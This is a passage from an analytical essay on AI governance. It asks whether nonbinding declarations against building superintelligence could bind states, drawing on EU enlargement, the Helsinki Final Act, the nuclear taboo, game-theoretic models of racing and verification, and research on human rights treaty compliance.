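Public support for enlargement was low, so voters did not force this result. But Schimmelfennig concedes he has no direct evidence that concern for reputation decided the outcome, because the records of private discussions were still closed. His main sign of entrapment is that opponents fell silent, but they could also have done so because they had come to see enlargement as good for security, or because they expected to recover their losses in later bargaining over money.

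Ukraine has since tried the same approach. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* describes how President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appealed to EU values to overcome obstacles to the membership application he submitted days after Russia invaded. Fear of Russia also gives EU governments a reason to support Ukraine, so this case is even harder to interpret.

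Entrapment works best where the standard is clear and consistent, because a government can reinterpret a vague one. The EU had a fairly clear standard, which was that new members had to be liberal democracies. The EU did not include Slovakia, which the research group Freedom House rated only partly free, among the first five countries it invited to talks.

### Risse, Ropp and Sikkink: the spiral model

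The political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink studied how repressive governments come to respect human rights. Risse and Ropp, in *Introduction and overview*, summarize the result, known as the spiral model, in five phases:

1. Repression. The government abuses its people, and little information gets out.
2. Denial. Campaigners abroad publicize the abuses, and the government replies that human rights norms give outsiders no right to interfere. By replying at all, it has joined the argument.
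3. Tactical concessions. To get critics off its back, it releases a few prisoners or signs a treaty.
4. Acceptance. It ratifies treaties, changes its laws and regularly refers to the norm in official business.
5. Habitual compliance. It follows the norm in practice, and campaigners have less to do.

A weak AI declaration most resembles a tactical concession. The government thinks it is giving up almost nothing, but the declaration gives domestic groups room to organize and a text to cite. Risse and Ropp call this phase precarious because the government may respond to the groups' growth with further concessions or a crackdown. The original research included successes, such as Chile, South Africa and Poland, and harder cases, such as Guatemala, Kenya and Indonesia. The researchers deliberately chose both kinds, so their cases can show how the process works but not how often it succeeds.

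Risse and Ropp admit that the model neglected powerful states, including the United States and China. Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, expect such states to resist outside pressure better than weak ones. They note that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government managed for a time to promote its own argument against a universal ban on torture. They also report that Morocco was the only authoritarian country to improve its human rights record without a change of regime. If AI followed the same pattern, China's promise to keep AI under human control would not constrain its present government much.

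Risse and Börzel find another obstacle when one party makes a promise that another has to keep. A government can order its soldiers not to torture more easily than it can change how private citizens behave. Most AI declarations face this obstacle because governments sign them but companies build the systems.

All three mechanisms need a clear standard, an audience, and a speaker who cares what that audience thinks of them, but the audiences differ. Elster's speakers are trying to win over listeners who have not taken sides, while Schimmelfennig's want to remain respected members of a group. In the spiral model, the pressure comes from a country's own citizens and their supporters abroad.

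### The Helsinki Final Act

The Helsinki Final Act is the best-known case of legally nonbinding commitments later being used against governments that endorsed them. It began as a Soviet diplomatic success. On August 1, 1975, 35 states signed it, including the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania. The Soviet Union had long wanted other countries to accept the borders that the Second World War had left in Europe, and the Act declared existing frontiers inviolable, though states could still change them peacefully and by agreement. In return, Western European governments had insisted on a principle of respect for human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and on promises about travel, family reunification and access to information.

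Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that several Politburo members had grave doubts about the humanitarian promises in the Helsinki Final Act. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that the Soviet government would remain master in its own house. Leonid Brezhnev signed, and Soviet newspapers printed the whole text, as the Act required.

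In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected reports of violations of the Helsinki Final Act and sent them to the governments that had signed it. Activists set up similar groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, more than 240 people, including the playwright Václav Havel, launched Charter 77 in January 1977. They cited the Final Act and two United Nations human rights treaties that their government had ratified, and asked it to obey its own laws.

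Both governments responded with arrests. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labor camp followed by five years of internal exile, and Havel spent almost four years in prison. By the time the Moscow group disbanded in 1982, most of its members were in prison, in exile or abroad. For years, the people who acted on the commitments in the Final Act were worse off for it.

The Act also provided for follow-up conferences, and Western diplomats used them to raise the cases of imprisoned activists. The US Congress created a commission in 1976 to monitor compliance. The pressure had little visible effect until Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West, came to power in 1985. His government let Orlov leave the country in 1986, released many other political prisoners in 1987 and stopped jamming Western radio stations in 1988, while a follow-up conference was under way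 in Vienna.

The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Helsinki Final Act contributed to the fall of communism. In his account, it gave scattered dissidents a common cause and foreign allies, and it made repression an obstacle to the trade and recognition that Soviet-bloc governments wanted. It also helped persuade reformers in Moscow that good relations with the West required change at home. When the regimes weakened in 1989, opposition leaders who had worked together in the Helsinki years were ready to take over.

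Other historians and political scientists explain 1989 without giving Helsinki much of a role. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasize Soviet economic decline, which made the arms race and the empire too expensive. Many accounts center on Gorbachev's refusal to send troops, which his predecessors had sent to Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Stephen Kotkin, in *Uncivil Society* (2009), points out that organized opposition was tiny almost everywhere except Poland, and argues that heavily indebted communist establishments collapsed from within.

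Comparing countries weakens the broadest version of Thomas's claim. Albania refused to sign the Helsinki Final Act, yet its communist government fell soon after the others. Romania signed it, but its security forces still fired on demonstrators in December 1989. The comparison is not decisive, since Albania's government may have fallen only because its neighbors' governments had.

The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim. The Final Act clearly changed what dissidents and Western diplomats did, and it probably influenced which concessions Gorbachev made and when. That influence would count as constraint, since some prisoners would otherwise have stayed in prison longer. But it took more than ten years and required activists willing to go to prison and a leader who wanted the West's approval. The AI summits have follow-up meetings, as the Helsinki process did, but none of the AI meetings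 examines how each signatory has kept its promises.

### Atomic weapons: campaigning for a ban while building the bomb

Advocates of a superintelligence taboo have a closer precedent in the early atomic age, when both superpowers proposed to abolish a weapon they were also building. In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons.

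On June 14, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Five days later Gromyko, then the Soviet representative, proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing stocks within three months of its taking effect. He left most questions about control for later.

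Each plan suited the government that proposed it. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm without much assurance that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb in secret.

Neither government paused its nuclear weapons program during the negotiations. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, the first 17 days after Baruch's speech. Soviet scientists started their first reactor that December and tested a bomb in August 1949. The American stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to 300 or more in 1950. This shows how much states can build while negotiating a ban, but it does not clearly meet the working test for organized hypocrisy, because both plans would have restricted production only after an agreement took effect.

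In March 1950 a Soviet-backed peace movement issued the Stockholm Appeal. It demanded an unconditional ban on atomic weapons and declared that the first government to use them would commit a crime against humanity. Organizers claimed hundreds of millions of signatures, including those of almost every Soviet adult. The appeal was convenient for the Soviet Union, which had only just acquired the bomb while the United States had hundreds. Much of the appeal was propaganda, and American officials dismissed it as such.

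Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that Soviet propaganda helped set the atomic bomb apart as disreputable, even though American military planners wanted to treat it as an ordinary weapon. Peace movements and governments without nuclear weapons, many of them sincere, also contributed. Using the bomb became politically damaging and later, in her view, close to unthinkable.

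Tannenwald's best evidence comes from private discussions. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on using atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They had little reason to say this in private unless they already felt the taboo limiting them. Tannenwald finds that officials in later wars were less and less willing even to consider nuclear options, and by the Gulf War of 1991 officials gave these options little serious thought.

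### The reply from deterrence

Many realists think fear of retaliation explains the same record more simply. After 1949, an American nuclear attack could have brought a Soviet response, either immediately or in a later crisis. Deterrence would also account for restraint against countries without nuclear weapons whose allies had them, such as North Vietnam. Officials could have rejected nuclear use in Vietnam on military grounds, without any taboo. In 1967 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that using tactical nuclear weapons there would bring no decisive advantage and could expose American forces to similar attacks.

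In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul takes a position between the two. He thinks states have held back partly to protect their reputations, but that this restraint is a tradition, which a government might break under enough pressure. Public opinion fits his view better than Tannenwald's. A taboo in the strict sense would forbid weighing a nuclear strike against other options, but Americans did so in the survey experiments that Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They became much more willing to support a nuclear strike when it was expected to work better than a conventional one.

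Deterrence doesn't fully explain the 1953 minutes, in which Eisenhower and Dulles treated the taboo as an obstacle in its own right. Tannenwald is probably right that opinion about the bomb made some difference. But the taboo and the fear of retaliation pushed leaders in the same direction, so we can't tell from the history of non-use how strong the taboo would have been alone.

### Use and building

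The nuclear taboo developed against using nuclear weapons but not against having them. Nine states now have them, and a government can condemn nuclear war while maintaining the means to fight one. A taboo on superintelligence would have to stop states from building it at all, which is harder.

A government that gives up using a weapon can still keep it to deter attack, but one that gives up building superintelligence has no such deterrent in reserve if a rival cheats. Its interests may therefore conflict with the taboo, whereas nuclear states usually had an interest in restraint.

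Outsiders can also detect a nuclear explosion and agree that it happened, but training a dangerous AI model produces no comparable event. The training takes place in data centers that also serve ordinary customers, and a military project may be secret.

Finally, no clear threshold separates superintelligence from earlier frontier models, whereas an explosion makes it clear that a weapon has been used.

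Most countries have never built nuclear weapons, and some have abandoned programs to do so. This is better evidence than the non-use of nuclear weapons that states can refrain from building something powerful. But inspections, alliances and pressure from the United States helped hold many of these countries back, so a taboo doesn't fully explain their restraint.

### Whether entrapment can stop a state from building

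Schimmelfennig's mechanism would have trouble enforcing a ban on superintelligence even if every government endorsed it, because entrapment silences opponents without changing what they want. Silence was enough for EU enlargement, since supporters could proceed once nobody openly blocked them. Under a ban, the leaders of a government with a frontier program would have to order the work to stop and keep it stopped, including in classified laboratories that critics can't observe, so a government that had lost the public argument could still keep building.

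The stakes also differ. Enlargement threatened some EU members with smaller subsidies and less influence. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would decide who dominated the world would risk far more by practicing the restraint they had endorsed, and might accept a reputation for hypocrisy instead.

The governments that matter most are the hardest to entrap. In September 2026 President Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Critics can't entrap him with a norm he openly rejects. China is more exposed, because other governments could quote its promise of human control to Beijing. But Chinese citizens who formed a group to monitor that promise would be taking risks much like those Orlov took.

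Entrapment might have more effect through countries that supply the industry. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call. If the Dutch government endorsed a ban on superintelligence, critics could ask why it licensed exports that helped someone build it. The Netherlands cares about its standing in Europe, and an export license is a specific decision that a court or parliament can examine. So far, though, the Dutch government has endorsed only procedures such as testing and reporting, and it would have to weigh any embarrassment against commercial interests and pressure from Washington.

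Promises of openness are easier to enforce through public pressure, because outsiders can see when a government breaks them. Critics could easily embarrass a signatory of the Paris Call that never published an evaluation. Such pressure could produce the inspections and reports that a ban on building advanced AI would later need, even if it could not produce the ban.

### Campaigners who treat declarations as a first step

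Several campaigners are already trying to turn mild endorsements into stronger ones. Three days after the Call for Control, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). He welcomed the calls that dozens of leaders had made that week and listed what he said each country must do to protect its citizens. His list included licenses that companies would need both to develop and to release a system, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

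This is close to what the Eastern European governments did. Aguirre starts from an aim the leaders have professed and draws a conclusion they avoided. His position is weaker than Poland's, which could point to a treaty that let any European state apply, because a signatory can reject his list without contradicting anything it signed.

The organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines made a similar bet in 2025. They didn't name the lines in the text, partly because they couldn't agree on wording and partly because they thought naming them would have made the project fail. They described the call as a first step and said they would work out specific prohibitions later. Critics who also worried about AI replied that supporters would think they had endorsed very different things. Entrapment theory supports this objection, since a government can easily reinterpret a vague commitment. Candidates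 for EU membership did gain a good deal from vague speeches, but a definite membership rule backed those speeches, and no such rule yet backs the AI declarations.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also worked in stages. According to Business Standard, he said in mid-September 2026 there was no time to prepare an AI summit for that month's General Assembly, but that one would make sense at the right moment, with "everybody on board". By the Barbados summit two months later, he was asking for a framework within a year. His requests have become more definite, as the first-step argument predicts. The United States and China, whose conduct would have to change most, have not promised to meet them.

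## The case that the gap reflects conditional restraint

A government may sincerely prefer that nobody build superintelligence and still try to build it, because it doubts that its rivals will hold back. Its endorsement of restraint would be honest, and its frontier program would be a precaution. If mistrust explains the gap between what states endorse and what they do, exposing the gap will change little, and states would need a way to check whether others are holding back.

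### How states that want the same thing end up racing

The political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The other states respond in kind, and everyone ends up worse off, even if nobody wanted a contest. Jervis used a story from Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would rather share a stag than have a hare to himself, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave goes after the hare. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the others will, but not otherwise.

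Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack was easier than defense and outsiders could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI nearly meets both conditions, because many officials believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else, and outsiders can't easily tell what a data center is for.

Andrew Kydd, another American political scientist, added uncertainty about motives in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Some states would return cooperation and others would exploit it, and a government can't be sure which kind it is facing. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would return cooperation. Two states that would both return it can still end up in an arms race if neither trusts the other enough. The level of trust each needs depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

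Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or race toward superintelligence. The illustrative payoffs below are the same for both states.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least 2/3.

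A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back will therefore race, even though it likes mutual restraint best. If the rival has the same doubts, it races too, and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4. From outside, they look like two states that never meant to hold back. Having more rivals makes restraint harder. If a state faced four rivals and thought each was 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, it would see only a 66% chance that all four would.

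A penalty for racing after signing makes restraint more attractive. If the penalty is 0.5, the payoff from racing is 1.5 + *p*, and the threshold falls to 50%. This assumes that audiences punish a signatory for racing whatever its rival does. If the promise is conditional, they may forgive a state that races only because its rival is racing. If they do, the same penalty lowers the threshold only to 57%. A conditional promise is therefore easier to make sincerely, but it does less to keep a wavering government from racing.

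Racing alone might instead yield 5, because the winner gains lasting dominance. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The expected payoff from racing would be 2 + 3*p*, and without a penalty for racing, restraint would not be worthwhile at any value of *p*. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would hold back only if the penalty were at least 1.

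Verification, by contrast, makes restraint less dangerous and cheating less profitable. Suppose there is an even chance of catching a racer early enough for the deceived state to restart its own program, which leaves both with a payoff of 2. The table shows how likely a rival must be to restrain itself before a state should do the same.

| Situation | Racing alone pays 3 | Racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
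| No penalty and no verification | 67% | Never |
| Penalty of 0.5 for racing after signing | 50% | Never |
| Penalty of 1 for racing after signing | 33% | 100% |
| Even chance of catching a racer in time, no penalty | 40% | 67% |

In this example, imperfect verification makes restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma, where a modest penalty does not. But the result depends on detecting the cheating early enough. If a few months' lead in superintelligence were decisive, a state that discovered the cheating late would still receive a payoff of 0.

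### Which game officials think they are in

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has stated this reasoning plainly. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit. He was speaking at an event held by the news site Breitbart in Washington on September 8, 2026, and added that there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

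Bessent cited China's conduct as his reason for continuing, but he did not say that the United States would pause if China did. His fear of losing fits either game, since restraining alone is the worst outcome in both. The Straits Times report suggests that he was answering Americans who object to large data centers near their homes. Citing China is a useful response to them whether or not the United States would pause if China did.

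Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, has made a similar argument. According to NDTV Profit, he said China was pushing for AI leadership because it would never allow any country to achieve dominance. Gao does not speak for the Chinese government, but his remarks show how each side can cite the other's program to justify its own.

Official talks have met with the same suspicion. American and Chinese delegations met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. According to four people who attended, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap."

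Americans are just as suspicious of China. Chinese officials say they are focusing on practical uses of AI, such as manufacturing and robots, rather than on matching humans at every intellectual task. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community find this hard to believe and wonder whether it conceals a secret program "hidden in the mountains somewhere." Sullivan thinks the Chinese position is largely genuine. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Swiss talks for the State Department, doubts it and says China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice.

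If Remler is right about the computing power, "China won't pause" is a weaker argument against American restraint than it sounds, because a country with a long lead could hold back for a while without ending up with the worst outcome. American officials reply that the lead is short, and The Straits Times describes Chinese models that are nearly as powerful as American ones and much cheaper to use. On the day Bessent spoke, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American models. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on such copying, an American pause would slow China too.

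Whether the two governments are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they think winning is worth. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a "winner-takes-all race." A policymaker who believes that probably values racing alone at 5, and more trust would not be enough to change their mind.

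Other governments seem to want limits as long as their adversaries accept them too. Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, called the REAIM talks on military AI a prisoner's dilemma, but governments with this preference face an assurance problem, which better verification might solve.

Officials can also change their minds about the payoffs. In 2026 the Trump administration, which had shown little interest in Biden's talks with China, began to explore an emergency channel after Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed both capitals. Such fear lowers the value of an uncontrolled race. If the payoff from mutual racing in the first version of the game is 1 instead of 2, the threshold for restraint falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though neither side trusts the other more. The channel was a small step, however, and neither government paused its program.

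### Aumann: why promises reveal so little

Two states that sincerely prefer restraint may not be able to solve the problem by telling each other so, for a reason the mathematician Robert Aumann explained in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In the example above, a state that plans to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival races, so it will promise restraint to encourage the rival to restrain. A state that plans to keep its promise will say the same thing, so the rival can't learn from the promise what the speaker will do.

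This is cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't directly change anyone's payoffs and binds no one. Aumann's result is stronger than the warning that enemies lie, because it applies even when both players prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome.

Economists have tested the argument with students playing for small sums, and the results conflict. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had 160 people in Manchester play games in which both players announced their intentions at the same time. In a game like Aumann's, players who had both promised to cooperate did so less than half the time. Both players cooperated in 18.5% of games with messages and 5.5% without. In a nearly identical game, a player who took the safe option gained nothing from the other's cooperation, and so had no reason to mislead anyone. More than 96% of choices after a mutual promise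 in that game were cooperative.

Promises worked much better in a Barcelona experiment with 162 people, reported in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998). Only one player in each pair could send a written message, and one version of the game had the same 2/3 threshold as the example above. Without messages, players made the cooperative choice 35% of the time across all versions. When the sender promised to cooperate, both the sender and the receiver did so 94% of the time. So people don't always behave as Aumann's logic predicts, even when a liar would profit.

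But Charness also found that promises failed under two conditions. When receivers knew that the sender had chosen an action before writing the message, cooperation after a promise fell to 52%, not statistically distinguishable from play without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised cooperation 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were to defect.

The AI declarations resemble the less successful versions of these experiments. Many governments sign at once, as in the Manchester experiment, and those with AI programs had usually started them before signing. If some also believe they would do best by racing while others hold back, their promises resemble those in Charness's prisoner's dilemma. The experiments may understate what promises can do between states, because the subjects were students who met anonymously for a few rounds, while governments deal with each other for decades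 and have reputations to lose.

### Steps that could show sincerity

Kydd's solution is a costly signal, a step that a state would be unwilling to take if it planned to exploit its rival. His main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without demanding matching cuts. A government planning to attack Western Europe would hardly have given up those tanks, so the announcement gave Western leaders better evidence of peaceful intentions than years of speeches had.

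To be useful, a signal has to reduce a deceiver's payoff by more than it reduces an honest state's. Spending a lot of money isn't enough. In the example, a sincere state that wins its rival's trust moves from mutual racing to mutual restraint and gains 2. A state whose payoff from racing alone is 5 gains 3 by winning the same trust and abusing it, so it would spend even more to look sincere.

*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has cited a $150 million investment in the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI as evidence of leadership. The research may be valuable, but a government that planned to race could fund it too. Opening a data center to foreign inspectors would be better evidence of restraint, because a government that was cheating would risk exposing its project, not just some commercial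 secrets.

Inspectors would need to know what a facility's chips had been doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed extra processor, built into an AI chip, that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Rivals would also have to trust this device. China might fear a hidden weakness in an American design, and Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One of their solutions is to pass everything through two processors, one made by each side, and lock the chip if the outputs differ.

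Factories would need supervision too. If inspectors took apart one in every thousand finished devices, they would have about a 63% chance of examining at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. States would also have to register existing powerful chips that lack such a device, and intelligence agencies would have to look for secret data centers. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but that a high degree of assurance would take longer. A government that says it would hold back if it could verify its rivals' restraint therefore has a real technical problem. It could also pay for work and offer inspections while engineers try to solve that problem.

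### When mistrust becomes an excuse

A government that intends to build superintelligence whatever others do can also justify this by saying that its rivals won't stop. If states can give this reason without saying what would satisfy them, no conduct could show that the reason was false. The claim deserves belief only if the government says what would make it hold back and helps create ways to check whether those conditions have been met.

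The United States does badly on both counts. It has named no conditions under which it would pause, and Karadeglija reports that President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His administration also stayed out of the G7 testing group. It might fear that inspectors would see inside American companies but not Chinese military laboratories. That would be a good reason to reject a particular scheme, but a government that wanted mutual restraint could describe one it would accept.

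China has not named its conditions either. The complaint it made in Switzerland about export controls may have been an opening position in a negotiation, but China asked for more chips without offering to build less with them. Chinese officials have reason to be suspicious, because a limit on computing power would preserve the American lead if both countries stopped at their current levels. Even so, they could propose terms they consider fair.

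A government can name conditions that its rival is bound to reject, so naming conditions does not prove sincerity. The 1946 American and Soviet plans to abolish atomic weapons both set such conditions. Conditions are more credible if the rival could meet them without becoming less safe than the state that proposed them.

### What a sincere conditional promise would contain

Kydd's and Aumann's arguments suggest what to look for in a text. A government that meant to hold back if others did would state:

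- what it would stop doing, in terms precise enough for outsiders to tell whether it had stopped
- which other states would have to stop too
- what evidence would satisfy it, and that it would accept the same checks itself
- how soon it would act once others met the conditions, and what it could do if one of them cheated
- what it would do immediately, before it trusted anyone

For example, a government could promise not to train any model with more than a stated amount of computing power, starting six months after the United States and China accepted the same limit and the same inspectors. In the meantime, it could open one of its own large data centers to those inspectors. It could keep building without hypocrisy until the others agreed.

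None of the joint texts of 2026 contains a promise of conditional restraint. The Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, does not say what its signatories would stop doing and leaves verification to a future institution. The signatories make no commitment that depends on what the United States or China does, so they could not later claim that their restraint had been conditional from the start.

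Under the Paris Call, developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and the signatories plan to use an existing international network to measure and evaluate advanced AI, ABC Color reports. Such tests could show that a model is dangerous, but not whether a state is secretly training another one. The signatories also say that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. That is a reason to promise restraint on the condition that others do the same, but the signatories don't make such a promise.

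On a more generous reading, states need a way to check promises of restraint before they make them. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the Call for Control's proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency was founded in 1957, 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and its inspectors now check the promises states made in the treaty. The Call contains no equivalent promise, but an AI institution could likewise learn to inspect data centers before any state agreed to limit what it trained in them. It would need access to American and Chinese data centers to help states restrain themselves over superintelligence, and neither country was among the Call's first signatories.

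## How states behave after signing: evidence from treaties

Countries that sign a treaty usually comply with it more than countries that don't, but this can be true even if signing changes nothing. Suppose 50 of 100 states sign a ban that has no effect on what any state does. Forty of the signers comply because they never wanted to do what the ban forbids, and ten of the non-signers comply for the same reason. Compliance is then 80% among signers and 20% among non-signers.

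This is called a selection problem, because states choose whether to sign. If the ban had also persuaded five of the ten reluctant signers to comply, compliance among signers would be 90%. An observer would see a gap of 70 percentage points, but signing would have caused only ten of those points. The same caution applies to the companies that already had safety frameworks when they promised at Seoul to publish them.

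Selection can also hide a treaty's real effect. Governments under criticism for torture may sign a treaty against it to quiet their critics. Suppose there are 50 signers and 50 non-signers, and that 10 of the signers and 40 of the non-signers would have complied without the treaty. If the treaty persuades five more signers to comply, compliance is 30% among signers and 80% among non-signers, so the treaty looks harmful even though it helped. James Vreeland reported a similar pattern in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008). He found that dictatorships with several political parties tend to torture more than other dictatorships and are also more likely to join the UN Convention against Torture.

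Researchers try to address the problem by comparing similar states, or the same state before and after it joined a treaty. Neither method is fully convincing, because a new leader may sign a treaty and also make a policy change that they would have made without it.

### Easy promises

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued that states keep most of their agreements even when there is little threat of punishment. They blamed most breaches on unclear wording, lack of capacity or events outside governments' control, and recommended assistance and openness instead of sanctions.

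Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt this shows that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who finds that an orchestra that lost 75% of its rehearsals plays no more wrong notes at concerts than one that kept them all, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

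Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. Both gain from cutting tariffs together, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit as the cuts get deeper. The countries can sustain a 5% cut if each punishes cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Even if one violation ended cooperation forever, they could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

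Those figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much countries care about the future. The relationship between depth and enforcement is more general, and it limits what a good record on easy promises can tell us about harder ones. Governments have mostly avoided contradicting their AI declarations, but these require very little. A ban on superintelligence would be much deeper for any state that wanted to build it.

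### Human rights treaties

On paper, human rights treaties require repressive governments to give up a means of staying in power. Many governments have ratified them anyway, formally accepting them as binding, so researchers have many cases to compare.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) studied genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament in 166 countries over nearly 40 years. On a torture scale from 1 (little or none) to 5 (rampant), countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture averaged 2.70 and the others 2.76. Countries with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention about half the time, similar to the 47% rate among countries at one of the highest recorded levels of killing.

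Hathaway then controlled for other influences on abuse, including war, wealth, democracy and the country's record the year before. None of the worldwide treaties was reliably associated with better conduct than these factors would predict. Ratifying the conventions on genocide and torture was sometimes associated with worse conduct, but this finding is fragile. The genocide result was statistically significant only when Hathaway included a separate control for each country, and the torture result only when she left those controls out. Her evidence that ratification brought no general improvement is stronger than her evidence that it did harm.

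Full democracies did somewhat better. Those that ratified certain treaties had better civil liberties and more women in parliament than expected, though those that ratified the torture convention had worse torture ratings.

Hathaway explains the poor results by noting that a treaty both creates law and announces a government's position. If outsiders reward the announcement and rarely check the conduct, a government can ratify a treaty instead of reforming. Her data are consistent with this argument that endorsement is cover. But she concedes that countries with worse practices may have been more willing to ratify. She also notes that a treaty could improve conduct everywhere, including in countries that never joined, and a comparison of members with nonmembers would miss this. Such a comparison would be especially likely to miss a successful taboo, which would restrain nonmembers too.

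Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, similarly found that states that had ratified more human rights treaties were more repressive than expected, but states whose citizens belonged to more international nongovernmental organizations were less so. They studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999, counting how many of six main UN human rights treaties each had ratified and measuring repression on a five-point scale of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment.

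The table shows their estimates of how likely an average autocracy was to practice widespread repression, the middle category on the scale.

| Links to international organizations | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 46% |
| Strong | 24% | 37% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises." In their account, governments ratify treaties without meaning to keep them, and activists then use the treaties to demand better treatment. The figures don't establish the second part of this account. An autocracy with six treaties and strong links to international organizations was still more likely to practice widespread repression than one with neither (37% against 32%). The model also estimates the effects of treaties and links separately, so it can't show that the treaties made the organizations more effective. The links counted are to international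 organizations in general, not just those that campaign for human rights.

The harmful effect of ratification is uncertain too. It lost statistical significance when Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for year-to-year differences that affected all countries.

### More abuse or better reporting

Both studies rely heavily on annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, whose standards may have become stricter over time. Suppose a police force beats 100 prisoners in 1980 and monitors learn of 20 cases. In 2000 it beats 60, but monitors now have better contacts and learn of 50. Reported beatings have more than doubled while actual beatings have fallen by 40%. Because countries ratified more treaties over the same years, the treaties would appear to have made things worse.

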